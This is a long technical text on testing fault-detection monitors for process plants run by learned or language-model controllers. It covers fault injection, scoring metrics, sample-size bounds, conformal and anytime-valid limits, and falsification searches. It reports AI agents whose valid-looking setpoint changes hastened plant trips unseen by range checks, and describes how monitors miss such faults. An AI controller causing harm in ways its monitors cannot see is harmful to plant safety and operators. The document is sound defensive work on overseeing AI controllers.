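| Failure | How to inject it | How it appears in the signals |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen output | Repeat the last command | The command stays constant while the readings change |
| Late output | Delay each command, for example by 7 minutes | Actuators respond late, and readings may begin to swing |
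| Stale inputs | Send old readings to the controller and live ones to the monitor | Commands match past conditions |
| Wrong tag | Swap two of the controller's inputs | Commands follow the wrong variable |
| Wrong unit | Convert one input incorrectly | The controlled variable settles away from its setpoint |
| Oscillation | Add an alternating term to the command | The actuator keeps reversing, although each sample may be within limits |
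| Plausible but wrong setpoint | Substitute another permitted value | The loop tracks the setpoint well while the plant moves towards a limit |
| Confident action outside the training range | Run the plant in conditions absent from the controller's training | Commands are valid and equipment is healthy, but the process deteriorates |

**Frozen and late outputs.** In steady operation, a frozen controller looks like a healthy one because little needs adjusting. Testers should therefore combine the freeze with a disturbance that calls for a response. For example, if the cooling water warms and the condenser's valve does not open further, that is clear evidence of a freeze.

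**Stale inputs.** The monitor should receive raw readings with their time stamps, because software that fills in missing readings can hide a failed sensor. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned control system for cooling valves in hotels. Its forecasting model replaces a missing reading with the average of the same unit's readings at that time of day over about three days. This is sensible for forecasting, but a monitor that received the filled-in values would have no sign of the lost sensor.

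**Wrong tags and units.** Suppose the reactor's 3.0 bar is an absolute pressure, but the AI controller receives gauge pressure, which is about 1 bar lower. The controller raises the pressure until its input reads 3.0 bar. By then the true pressure is about 4.0 bar, and the trip acts. Unlike with a faulty transmitter, the monitor's reading is correct and shows the whole rise. Comparing the controller's input with the monitor's would reveal the error at the first sample.

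Mismatched signals also occur in practice. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a field trial in which a reinforcement-learning controller used the temperature of the air returning to a home's cooling system, while the thermostat that switched the system used its own sensor. The thermostat often stopped the cooling early, so the system used less energy than the controller had predicted, and the controller then learned from the distorted data. The team had accepted the mismatch to get better temperature data. The main sign of the problem was the persistent gap between predicted and actual behaviour, since no component was broken.

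A detector that averages readings over half an hour, as the MathWorks example does, would smooth out a ten-minute oscillation. A monitor can instead count how often an actuator changes direction or track how much its position varies.

In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's runs, a language-model agent lowered the level setpoint of a leaking drum, so the level loop withdrew more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened. The setpoint was within its permitted range and the loop worked properly, so neither a range check nor a check on control error would have raised an alarm. A material balance around the drum could have revealed the leak.

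In another scenario, a hydrogen vent lost capacity, and two configurations of the agent repeatedly changed the throughput and the pressure setpoint. Both runs ended in a trip, roughly 50 and 60 minutes after the simulation removed the fault. Testers should therefore continue each run well after the fault ends and check whether the monitor detects the damage the controller is still causing.

Safety limits on commands can hide a controller's failure. Ali and colleagues let a valve move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so if the controller wrongly requests full closure, a valve that is 60% open takes half an hour to close. A rate check on the limited command would never raise an alarm, so the monitor should receive both the original request and the limited command.

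The controller's reward, the score it learns to maximise, is a poor sign of whether it is working properly. Ali and colleagues warn that rewarding low energy use can teach a controller to keep the valve closed, which earns reward while the rooms become uncomfortable. They set the energy part of the reward to zero.

**Action outside the training range.** *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a case from a real building, where the controller had trained on about a month of data from January and February. On 11 March, a much hotter day than any in those data, it shut off the cooling, an ordinary command that was wrong only because of the hot weather. Retraining on all the available data corrected the problem.

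Some designs use the controller's own uncertainty to detect when it is likely to perform badly. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a learned controller hands control of a power network to a conventional optimiser when its uncertainty passes a threshold. The designers set the threshold on held-out cases so that the optimiser takes over in a chosen share of the states in which the controller performed badly. That share may not hold for new kinds of states, so a test should include cases in which the controller is wrong but its uncertainty is low.

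*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) instead compares a learned model's predictions with the system's behavior. The method detected changed gravity in simulated robots and unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. A large prediction error shows that something is unfamiliar, but not whether the plant or the controller is at fault. *AURORA* (2025) attributes the fault to the controller if the model still predicts the plant accurately while control is poor. The derivation of this rule assumes noise-free measurements, so testers would need to check how often it is wrong on realistic signals.

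### Published evidence under learned control

Very little work from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how well a monitor detects faults while a reinforcement-learning controller runs a process plant. The abstract of *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor and del Rio Chanona, 2025) lists process control, optimisation and supply chains as application areas, but not fault detection.

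Other studies cover parts of the problem. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) compares how well controllers tuned by reinforcement learning recover from attacks, but it doesn't score a monitor's detection of them. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a simulated counterpart of a nuclear reactor, with both anomaly detection and a reinforcement-learning control option, but its example with bursts of lost data uses two conventional types of controller. Alhazmi tested a language-model supervisor in 13 Tennessee Eastman scenarios, all based on the simulator's own disturbances and setpoint changes, with no added sensor or actuator faults.

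The acetone benchmark comes closer, because its monitor runs alongside a language-model agent and its faults include sensor and valve failures. But it was designed to compare ways of checking the agent's proposals, and ordinary control loops still operate the valves. A plant where AI controls the process directly therefore has no published detection rate to rely on and has to measure its own.

### Running the same fault under several controllers

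The basic test injects the same fault, with the same seed and disturbances, under the old controller, the AI controller and a retrained version of it. Each controller needs its own matched normal run, because each moves the healthy plant differently. In the campaign outlined earlier, repeating the 480 runs at other operating points under all three controllers would take 1,440 fault runs and 90 normal runs.

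Testers can score every run with two versions of the monitor, one that receives the controller outputs and one that does not. This needs no extra simulation as long as the alarm does not trigger a takeover. The pattern of results helps to locate the problem:

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm under the old controller but not under the AI controller | The AI controller masks the fault | Look for actuators that compensate, and add them to the monitor's inputs |
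| Alarm in both the fault run and its matched normal run | The AI controller has moved the operating point | Count a false alarm, not a detection, and refit the monitor |
| Alarm only when the monitor receives controller outputs | The evidence is in the actuators | Keep these inputs, and test what happens if they are lost |
| Alarm under the AI controller but not under its retrained version | Retraining has changed how the controller compensates or where it runs the plant | Approve the monitor only for the version tested |

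The retrained version matters because two policies can achieve the same production while using the valves differently. In Ali and colleagues' hotel system, the controller can learn every night and replace itself automatically if the new version scores well enough. A plant with such a system needs a rule for when to test again, because the version that testers approved could be replaced the next day.

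Controller outputs help reveal masked faults, but they also make the monitor specific to one controller. In the acetone plant, if the pressure reads 0.1 bar above its setpoint, the loop opens the vent by 1 percentage point at once and by about 3.3 more for each hour the error lasts. A monitor fitted to data from this loop learns that pattern. If an AI controller opens the vent earlier or further, it breaks the pattern, and Q rises even though the plant is healthy. The version with controller outputs must therefore be fitted to normal runs under the AI controller for a fair comparison with the version without them.

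A monitor can avoid some of this dependence by modelling what an actuator does to the plant. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) learns from fault-free data how actuator values affect later sensor readings, then looks for changes in that effect. A valve that delivers less flow for the same opening is faulty whichever controller commanded it. The method needs data in which the actuators move enough to separate their effects, so a small test signal is useful here too. A model that Ali and colleagues fitted to ordinary building records sometimes learned only that the old controller opened the valve when the room was hot.

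The frequency-response method used on the Tennessee Eastman plant can also help, since comparing control strategies is one of its proposed uses. Testers could apply the same small test signal to ten normal runs under each version of the controller. If the results clearly differed between versions, they would need to refit the monitor before repeating the fault runs. Finding no difference would not rule one out, because ten runs are too few.

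Some slow faults may stay hidden whatever signals the monitor receives. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to design small changes to a system's inputs that make such faults easier to identify. In the drifting-transmitter example, a brief change to the vent's opening would have a slightly different effect at 3.5 bar than at 3.0 bar. These changes can make control worse, so the team should run the same changes on the healthy virtual plant and check that the disturbance stays within normal operating limits.

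## Scoring the monitor and searching for missed faults

After the fault runs and normal runs, the team knows when each fault began, when the monitor raised an alarm and what the plant's true state was. It must then judge whether the monitor meets the requirement and how confident it can be in that result, given the number of runs. Ordinary sampling can easily miss the unusual combinations of conditions in which a good monitor fails, so testers should also deliberately search for them.

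### Four measures to report

| Measure | How to calculate it | Limit for the low-reading transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected in time | Runs with an alarm inside the permitted delay, divided by all runs in which the fault took effect | The pass mark that the team set in advance |
| Detection delay | The median, the 95th percentile and the longest delay | 12 minutes |
| False alarms per day | Alarms in normal runs, divided by the simulated days | 3 |
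| Detection at the alarm budget | The first measure again, with the monitor's limit fixed so that false alarms stay within the budget | The same pass mark |

Testers need a rule for alarms that come too early. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which evaluates methods for finding broken sensors in a network, counts an alarm on a faulty sensor as false if it comes before the fault begins. The same rule suits a plant, so a monitor gets no credit for an alarm that starts two minutes before a fault, even if the alarm is still active when the fault begins.

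An average delay can mislead. Suppose monitor A raises its alarm after 9 minutes in each of 20 runs, while monitor B takes 2 minutes in 16 runs and 30 minutes in the other four. B has the shorter average, 7.6 minutes, but it misses the 12-minute deadline in a fifth of the runs. The average also leaves out runs with no alarm, which makes a poor monitor look fast. A plot of the share of faults detected by each minute is better, with undetected faults kept in the total.

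For the fourth measure, testers set the limit using normal runs and keep it fixed while scoring the fault runs. Some monitors have few possible limits. One detector in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* produced only about 11 distinct scores over roughly 11,500 normal samples, which left it essentially one usable limit at a tight budget. The study reports the detection rate at the last limit that stays within the budget, because a rate interpolated between two limits would describe a monitor that nobody could install.

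Its detection rates are also per sample. A monitor that flags 5% of faulty samples might have flagged every fault briefly or one fault in 20 from start to finish. Plant operators need to know which, so the main measure should be the share of faults detected in time.

A validation report should give results for each fault separately, because a respectable average can hide a complete failure on one of them. On the Tennessee Eastman simulation, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best classical detector for each disturbance scored 1.00 on six of the study's seven disturbances and 0.00 on the seventh, a replay of old readings. The average was 0.86.

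### What F1, curve areas and point adjustment hide

Research papers usually give other scores. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged samples that are really faulty, with recall R, the share of faulty samples that the monitor flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The F1 score depends heavily on how much of the test data is faulty. On a classic Tennessee Eastman test run, with 160 normal and 800 faulty samples, a useless monitor that flags every sample has a precision of 0.83, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91.

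Hartung and colleagues compared 27 entries, eight of which tied at an F1 of 0.9333. One of the eight was an untrained neural network with random weights, included as a baseline. They do not explain the tie, but a monitor that flagged every sample would also score 0.9333 if seven eighths of the samples were faulty.

F1 also doesn't depend on when the alarm comes. A monitor that flags only the first 400 of those 800 faulty samples has the same F1 as one that flags only the last 400. At one sample every three minutes, the second monitor raises the alarm 20 hours late.

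The area under the ROC curve summarises how well the scores separate faulty from normal samples over every possible limit, including limits that would flood the control room. Two invented monitors show the problem:

| | Monitor C | Monitor D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty samples flagged as the false-positive rate rises | Jumps to 60% at once, then climbs evenly to 100% | Climbs evenly from 0 to 100% by a false-positive rate of 10% |
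| Area under the curve | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Faulty samples flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 60% | 1% |

D wins on area and would be nearly worthless at three false alarms a day.

Point adjustment distorts scores the most. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the scorer counts every sample of a fault as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. This is sensible because one alarm can be enough to prompt action, but it also gives a detector full credit for a fault when it flags a single sample by chance.

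Take a "monitor" that ignores the plant and flags 1% of samples at random. For a fault that lasts 300 samples, the chance of at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} = 0.951$$

So the random monitor flags at least one sample during the fault about 95% of the time. If the test also contains 2,700 normal samples, it flags about 27 of them. With three flags during the fault, its ordinary F1 is 0.02. Point adjustment counts all 300 fault samples as detected, which raises the F1 to 0.96. Kim and colleagues note that faults in the usual benchmarks last between 100 and 5,000 samples, long enough for this effect to matter.

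A detection deadline makes the random monitor much less likely to get credit by luck. Within 12 minutes, or 24 samples, it raises at least one flag 21% of the time, and only 2.4% of the time if it must also meet a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a version of point adjustment that counts a fault as detected only if the detector flags it within the first k steps. This version can still give unreasonably high precision, according to the paper, so testers should report false alarms per day separately.

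Researchers have proposed several replacements for point adjustment. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them with detectors that had no skill, mainly on an archive of 250 data series. The test counted a score as inflated on a series if a no-skill detector reached 90% of the best real detector's result. With one random attempt, this happened on at most 11% of the series. When Lyu kept the best of several attempts, the scores diverged:

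| Score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (credits alarms near a fault) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Machine learning researchers often try many random seeds and report the best result. A plant team can do the same by accident if it trains a neural monitor ten times and keeps the version that scores best on the final test. Keeping the tuning seeds separate from the test seeds prevents this. The precision–recall area is the safest of these scores for comparing methods, but it still averages over alarm limits that the plant would never use.

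### How many runs are enough

Suppose a monitor misses a share p of faults and the team makes n independent runs. The chance of no misses at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a monitor with a miss rate of p or worse would seldom produce a clean record, so a clean record supports the claim "below p" at 95% confidence. Solving for n gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a miss rate of 10%, this is 28.4, so the team needs 29 runs. For 1%, it is 298.1, so the team needs 299. If the plan allows one miss, the chance of passing has a second term, for the n different runs in which the miss could occur:

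$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

The smallest n that satisfies this for p = 10% is 46. The same method gives the rest of the table:

| Misses allowed | To show below 10% | To show below 5% | To show below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The team has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans 29 runs but adds 17 more, for a total of 46, when it gets one miss, a monitor that misses exactly 10% of faults has a 7.2% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it can pass at either 29 or 46 runs.

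Good monitors also often fail a test that allows no misses. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5%, well within a 10% limit, gets through 29 runs without a miss only 23% of the time. A team that can do more runs should allow a few misses.

The worked campaign ran ten seeds at each rung of the ladder. If the monitor detects the fault in all ten, that supports a miss rate below 26% for that rung, which is enough to show where detection begins to fail but not enough to accept the monitor.

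The calculation also applies to delays. In 59 independent runs, the chance that every delay falls below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The longest of the 59 delays is therefore an upper limit on the 95th percentile, at 95% confidence.

False alarms need a different formula because they can happen at any time. If they occur independently at an average of λ a day, the chance of none in T days is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

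$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

One day without false alarms therefore supports a false-alarm rate below three a day, and 30 such days support a rate below one in ten days. The monitor may raise some false alarms and still pass. For a rate below three a day, it can raise at most 20 in ten days of normal operation. The revised Tennessee Eastman simulator runs 30 days of normal operation in less than three minutes.

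All these bounds assume independent runs, so each run needs its own seed. For the same reason, the team should count a burst of false alarms as one event when computing the bounds and check the ten-minute limit separately.

The bounds hold only for the mix of faults that the testers sampled. If the fault starts during a change of throughput in 1% of the runs, a monitor that misses half of those faults adds only half a percentage point to its overall miss rate. It would not be surprising if that monitor caught every fault in 299 runs, since only about three would involve these transients. If transients matter, they need a separate set of 29 or 299 runs. Calculating overall risk from the results for separate faults also requires knowing how often each fault occurs, which is a matter for the functional-safety standards.

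### Setting limits for a monitor that never stops testing

The bounds above judge a limit that already exists. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing one with a known false-alarm rate, whatever model produces the scores. The team runs the finished monitor on n normal samples that it did not use for fitting and keeps their scores. For each new score s, it calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of stored scores} \ge s)}{n+1}$$

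and raises an alarm if p is no greater than a chosen level α. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) plots this value on a control chart with a line at α, so an operator can read the chart without understanding the model behind it.

With 999 stored scores and α = 0.001, the monitor raises an alarm only when the new score is higher than all of them. If the plant is healthy, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. How often false alarms occur depends on the sampling interval. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses the same α and notes that sampling every 10 seconds gives a false alarm about every three hours. Sampling every 30 seconds gives one about every eight hours.

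The guarantee is an average over all the sets of scores that the team might have stored, so the false-positive rate for a particular set can be higher. With 999 independent scores, there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.3%, or about nine false alarms a day. A tolerance limit bounds the rate for the set the team actually has, at a chosen confidence level. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) sets its threshold this way and distinguishes this bound from the conformal guarantee. For a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, the team would use the highest of 2,995 normal scores as the threshold, since 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 5%.

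Conformal prediction also assumes exchangeability. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) informally defines this as the stored scores and the new one arising symmetrically, so that none has a privileged position. Consecutive plant readings break this assumption because each resembles the one before. If each 30-sample disturbance in the acetone plant counts as one observation, the plant's 3,040 normal samples amount to only about 100 observations.

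One remedy is to calibrate on whole runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this for a two-armed robot by reducing each normal run to its highest score. In a virtual plant, testers could simulate 99 normal days with independent seeds and set the limit at the highest score from any of them. A new normal day then has at most a 1% chance of crossing the limit, however closely the samples within a day are related. According to the paper, wear, sensor drift and changing conditions can still invalidate the guarantee after deployment.

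*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) instead assigns learned, unequal weights to the stored scores and derives a false-alarm bound that does not require exchangeability. Testers should try such a monitor on the slowly drifting transmitter, because the monitor might adapt to the drift instead of flagging it.

#### Anytime-valid monitoring

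Limiting the false-alarm rate per sample does not prevent false alarms over a long period. With independent samples and a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 94%. That may be acceptable for an advisory alarm with a budget of three false alarms a day, but not for an alarm that takes control away from the AI controller. Anytime-valid methods bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long the monitor runs or when someone checks or stops it.

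Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, build such a monitor from a running total of evidence, M. It starts at 1, and each new sample multiplies it by a factor E. The factor can be large or small, but as long as the assumption under test is true, its expected value given everything observed so far is at most 1. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. A result called Ville's inequality then gives

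$$P\left(\sup_{t \ge 0} M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

This can be explained with a gambler who starts with 1 euro and plays only fair or unfavourable games. On average, the gambler finishes with at most 1 euro. If the gambler stops on reaching 100 euros, and this happens with probability q, the average final amount is at least 100q euros, so q cannot exceed 1%.

In this monitor, the assumption under test concerns a barrier certificate, a learned function B of the plant's state. B is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. The evidence factor is

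$$E_{t+1} = 1 + \lambda_t\,(B_{t+1} - B_t)$$

where λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses from earlier samples only. Repeated rises in B multiply up quickly, while a brief fluctuation has little lasting effect.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed faults. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a forecast that the system will become unsafe. The system may also move towards the unsafe region without an alarm if its behaviour remains consistent with the certificate. Testers still have to inject faults and measure the detection delay.

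A stricter guarantee lengthens that delay. Suppose a fault multiplies the evidence by 1.2 at every sample. With α = 1%, M has to reach 100, which takes 26 samples. At 30-second intervals, that is 13 minutes, one minute too long for the transmitter.

Restarting the evidence also lets false alarms add up over time. Cao and colleagues reset it at the start of each episode, so the bound of α applies to each episode separately. A plant that restarts its monitor every day at α = 1% could expect up to 3.65 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year at 1%, the team could divide that 1% equally among the 365 days. This would raise the threshold to 36,500 and the delay in the example to 29 minutes. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) gives a related warning that, when a monitor starts a new total at every possible fault time and tracks the largest,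 the guarantee for a single total does not automatically apply to the maximum.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that allow a range of probabilities instead of one exact value. Its bound holds for every process consistent with the model, so it suits plants where engineers know the noise and disturbances only roughly. If normal operation falls outside the model's range, the bound no longer applies.

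Measurements from outside process control suggest the choice of monitor can matter a lot. *Who Drifted* (2026) monitored the quality of language-model evaluations. In two datasets, a standard test on a rolling window raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of the data streams without drift. An anytime-valid monitor raised false alarms on only 3% and still detected between 83% and 100% of the real drifts. Plant data have stronger correlations and different faults, so these figures do not predict how either method would perform in a plant.

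Many older methods specify an average run length, the mean time to a false alarm. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that this constrains only the mean, so false alarms can still be likely early on. For example, a monitor that raises a false alarm on the first day half the time, and otherwise after 200 days, has an average of about 100 days. A specification that uses an average should also limit the chance of a false alarm in the first day or week.

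| Way of setting the limit | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, per sample | False-alarm chance at each sample, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeable samples |
| Tolerance limit | False-alarm rate for this calibration set, at a stated confidence | Independent samples from the same normal operation |
| Conformal, per run | Chance of any false alarm in a new run | Exchangeable runs |
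| Anytime-valid | Chance of ever raising a false alarm before a restart | A correct statement of what normal operation allows |
| Average run length | Mean time to a false alarm | Depends on the method |

### Searching for the faults a monitor misses

Random runs estimate how often a monitor misses faults, while a search looks for the particular fault, timing and operating conditions that cause a miss. To steer the search, a computer needs a number that shows how close each run came to a miss.

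Signal temporal logic provides one. It is a formal language for requirements about signals over time, with operators such as "always" (**G**) and "at some time within" (**F**). From the moment the transmitter fault starts, the requirement might be

$$\varphi = \mathbf{F}_{[0,12]}(\text{alarm}) \;\lor\; \mathbf{G}(\text{pressure} < 4.0)$$

The requirement is that either the monitor raises an alarm within 12 minutes or the true pressure stays below the trip. Without the pressure condition, the search could shrink the fault to almost nothing and report a harmless miss.

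Each run then gets a robustness score, ρ, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the standard rules for calculating it: "always" takes the smallest margin over the period, "at some time" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of two margins. It follows that "or" takes the larger.

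An alarm that is simply on or off would give the search nothing to follow, so testers should use the monitor's underlying score. Let r be the larger of T²/67.9 and Q/5.07, the acetone plant's two statistics divided by their limits. The monitor needs three high samples in a row, so the alarm's margin is

$$\rho_{\text{alarm}} = \max_t \min(r_t, r_{t+1}, r_{t+2}) - 1$$

over the 12 minutes. The pressure's margin is 4.0 minus the highest true pressure, in bar. These runs are invented:

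| Transmitter error and conditions | Alarm margin | Pressure margin | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 bar, steady operation | 2.1 | −0.02 | 2.1: detected in time |
| 0.3 bar, steady operation | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7: undetected but harmless |
| 0.7 bar, during a throughput change, setpoint at 3.4 bar | −0.1 | −0.02 | −0.02: a dangerous miss |

The "or" compares the two margins directly, so testers have to put them on comparable scales. Here a margin of one unit means 1 bar of pressure or a score at twice its limit.

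Falsification is the search for a run with a negative robustness score. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic loop. An optimiser proposes an input, the simulator runs it, and a program computes the score. The optimiser then uses all the results so far to propose an input that should score lower. The loop ends at the first negative score or when it reaches the simulation limit. For a monitor, the inputs would be the fault's size and start time, the throughput, the setpoint and the disturbances.

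#### A steam condenser under a neural controller

*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) applied falsification to a simulated steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. The search varied the flow of steam into the condenser. With a constant flow, the robustness was 0.206. A local search, which improves an input in small steps, reduced the robustness to 0.0003 by changing the flow pattern but did not find a violation.

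The study also compared four search methods on the condenser. Their average lowest scores were 0.0843, 0.0503, −0.0018 and −0.0016. The negative scores show that the last two methods found violations, which a team using only one of the other methods might have missed. The study tested the controller, but the procedure is the same for a monitor, with the monitor's requirement in place of the controller's.

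AI controllers may make the search harder. Song and colleagues built learned controllers for nine simulated systems, including a chemical reactor, a steam condenser and a water tank, and concluded that existing falsification methods were not effective enough on them. Newer methods may do better. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model propose the inputs, giving it the names of the signals and the moment when each run came closest to failure. On 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, it needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools, and on six it typically succeeded at the first attempt. A language model can infer from a name such as "throttle" which way to change an input, and plant tags with clear descriptions might help in the same way.

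#### Adaptive stress testing

A plain falsifier may return a miss that depends on a highly improbable combination of disturbances. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for likely failures. At each step of the simulation, a search program chooses the next disturbance. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable choice, usually the negative logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Developers often use reinforcement learning for the search, as *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does for falsification.

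Suppose the disturbances follow independent normal distributions and two sequences of ten steps both cause a miss. In the first, every step is one standard deviation from its mean. In the second, one step is four standard deviations away and the rest are at their means. A disturbance of z standard deviations adds z²/2 to the penalty, so the total is 5 for the first sequence and 8 for the second. The first is about 20 times as likely (e³), so the engineers should look at it first.

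#### What a search result means

A miss found by a search proves that the monitor can fail in that simulation under those conditions, but it does not show how often the monitor fails. If an optimiser produces 50 misses in 200 runs, testers cannot conclude that the miss rate is 25%, because the optimiser chose the runs to cause misses. The sample-size formulas do not apply to these runs either. Testers should repeat the run to confirm the miss, simplify it until they know which conditions cause it, and keep it as a permanent test for later versions of the monitor. They can then make random runs under similar conditions to learn how wide a range of conditions causes misses.

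A search that finds nothing does not prove that the monitor works. The local search on the condenser stopped 0.0003 short of a violation and could not show whether one existed. The way testers describe the inputs also limits what a search can find. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues define a car's throttle by seven values over 50 seconds and interpolate between them, so their search cannot try a rapid flutter. If plant testers set the cooling-water temperature once an hour, no search will find a miss that occurs only when the temperature dips for ten minutes. When a search finds nothing, testers should report the input ranges, time spacing, search method and number of simulations with that result.

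### Estimating the rate of rare misses

Importance sampling gives a rate while still concentrating on difficult cases. Let f(x) be the probability of condition x in real operation and g(x) the probability with which testers choose it. Each run that ends in a miss counts with weight f/g:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{miss}_i]\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

The weights cancel the testers' bias. A condition they choose 50 times too often counts for a fiftieth as much, so the estimate is correct on average. This works only if g assigns a nonzero probability to every condition in which a miss could happen.

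Suppose 1% of faults start during a change of throughput. Testers make half of their 200 runs in such transients and half in steady operation:

| Condition | Share in real operation | Share of test runs | Weight | Runs | Misses | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 100 | 40 | 40 × 0.02 ÷ 200 = 0.4% |
| Steady | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

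The estimated miss rate is 0.4%, although the monitor missed faults in 20% of the test runs. Ordinary sampling would have put only about two of the 200 runs in transients, so it would probably have revealed little about those conditions.

The estimate is uncertain because a single miss in steady operation would have added 1.98 ÷ 200, or about 1 percentage point, more than tripling the result. A hundred steady runs without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate in steady operation is below about 3%. Testers should therefore report the largest weight and an upper bound for each condition as well as the estimate. They also need a defensible source for f, such as plant records of how often throughput changes, because the estimated miss rate doubles to 0.8% if 2% of faults start during transients instead of 1%.

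## How far simulator results hold on a real plant

These tests measure a monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate on a simulated plant. More runs narrow the error bounds, but the bounds cover only chance variation within the simulation. If the simulated sensors have half the noise of the real ones, every run will contain that error, and adding runs won't reduce it.

Two studies from 2026 compared the same detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on real process data. Both trained each detector separately on each process, so they show how well a method carries over when it is retrained. A monitor trained on simulated data and then used unchanged in a plant could do worse.

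### Thirty methods on a pilot plant

In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 26 deep-learning and four classical detectors. Their real data come from a pilot distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich, with two columns, 34 sensors and actuators, and a capacity of 5 tonnes a year. The team ran the plant on water, a mixture of butanol and water, and a mixture containing poly(oxymethylene) ethers (OME). Clogging, instrument failures and operator errors occurred during routine operation, and the team induced the fault types that did not.

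| Data | Faulty share of test samples | Mean F1 | Best F1 | F1 from flagging every sample | Mean precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman | 83% in a classic fault run | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.91 | 0.906 |
| OME | 36% | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.53 | 0.491 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.58 | 0.376 |
| Water | 25% | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.40 | 0.216 |

The mean F1 fell from 0.859 in simulation to 0.532 across the three real data sets. Part of that drop is unrelated to the detectors, because the F1 of a monitor that flags everything (fifth column) also falls, from 0.91 to between 0.40 and 0.58. The ratio of the two means is therefore not a sound way to convert a simulated score into a plant score.

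On the real butanol data, the average method scored below that useless monitor. A detector that assigns random scores gets a precision–recall area about equal to the share of the data that is faulty, and the average method was slightly below that level on both butanol and water. These comparisons are approximate because Hartung and colleagues used versions of both scores that measure the overlap between flagged and faulty periods. Still, the results suggest that a typical method had little skill on two of the three data sets.

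The ranking changed as well. These are four methods' positions out of 30 by F1, from the supporting information for the paper:

| Method | Tennessee Eastman | Butanol and water | OME | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-VAE, a recurrent autoencoder | 1 | 23 | 1 | 13 |
| LSTM-2S2-P, a recurrent forecasting model | 28 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| TadGAN, a generative network | 27 | 28 | 3 | 7 |
| PCA | 19 | 13 | 22 | 5 |

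Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Calculated from the published rankings of all 30 methods, the correlation with Tennessee Eastman is 0.45 for OME, 0.08 for water and 0.00 for butanol. Many scores are close together, so some differences in rank mean little. Even so, the method that ranked first in simulation ranked 23rd on butanol.

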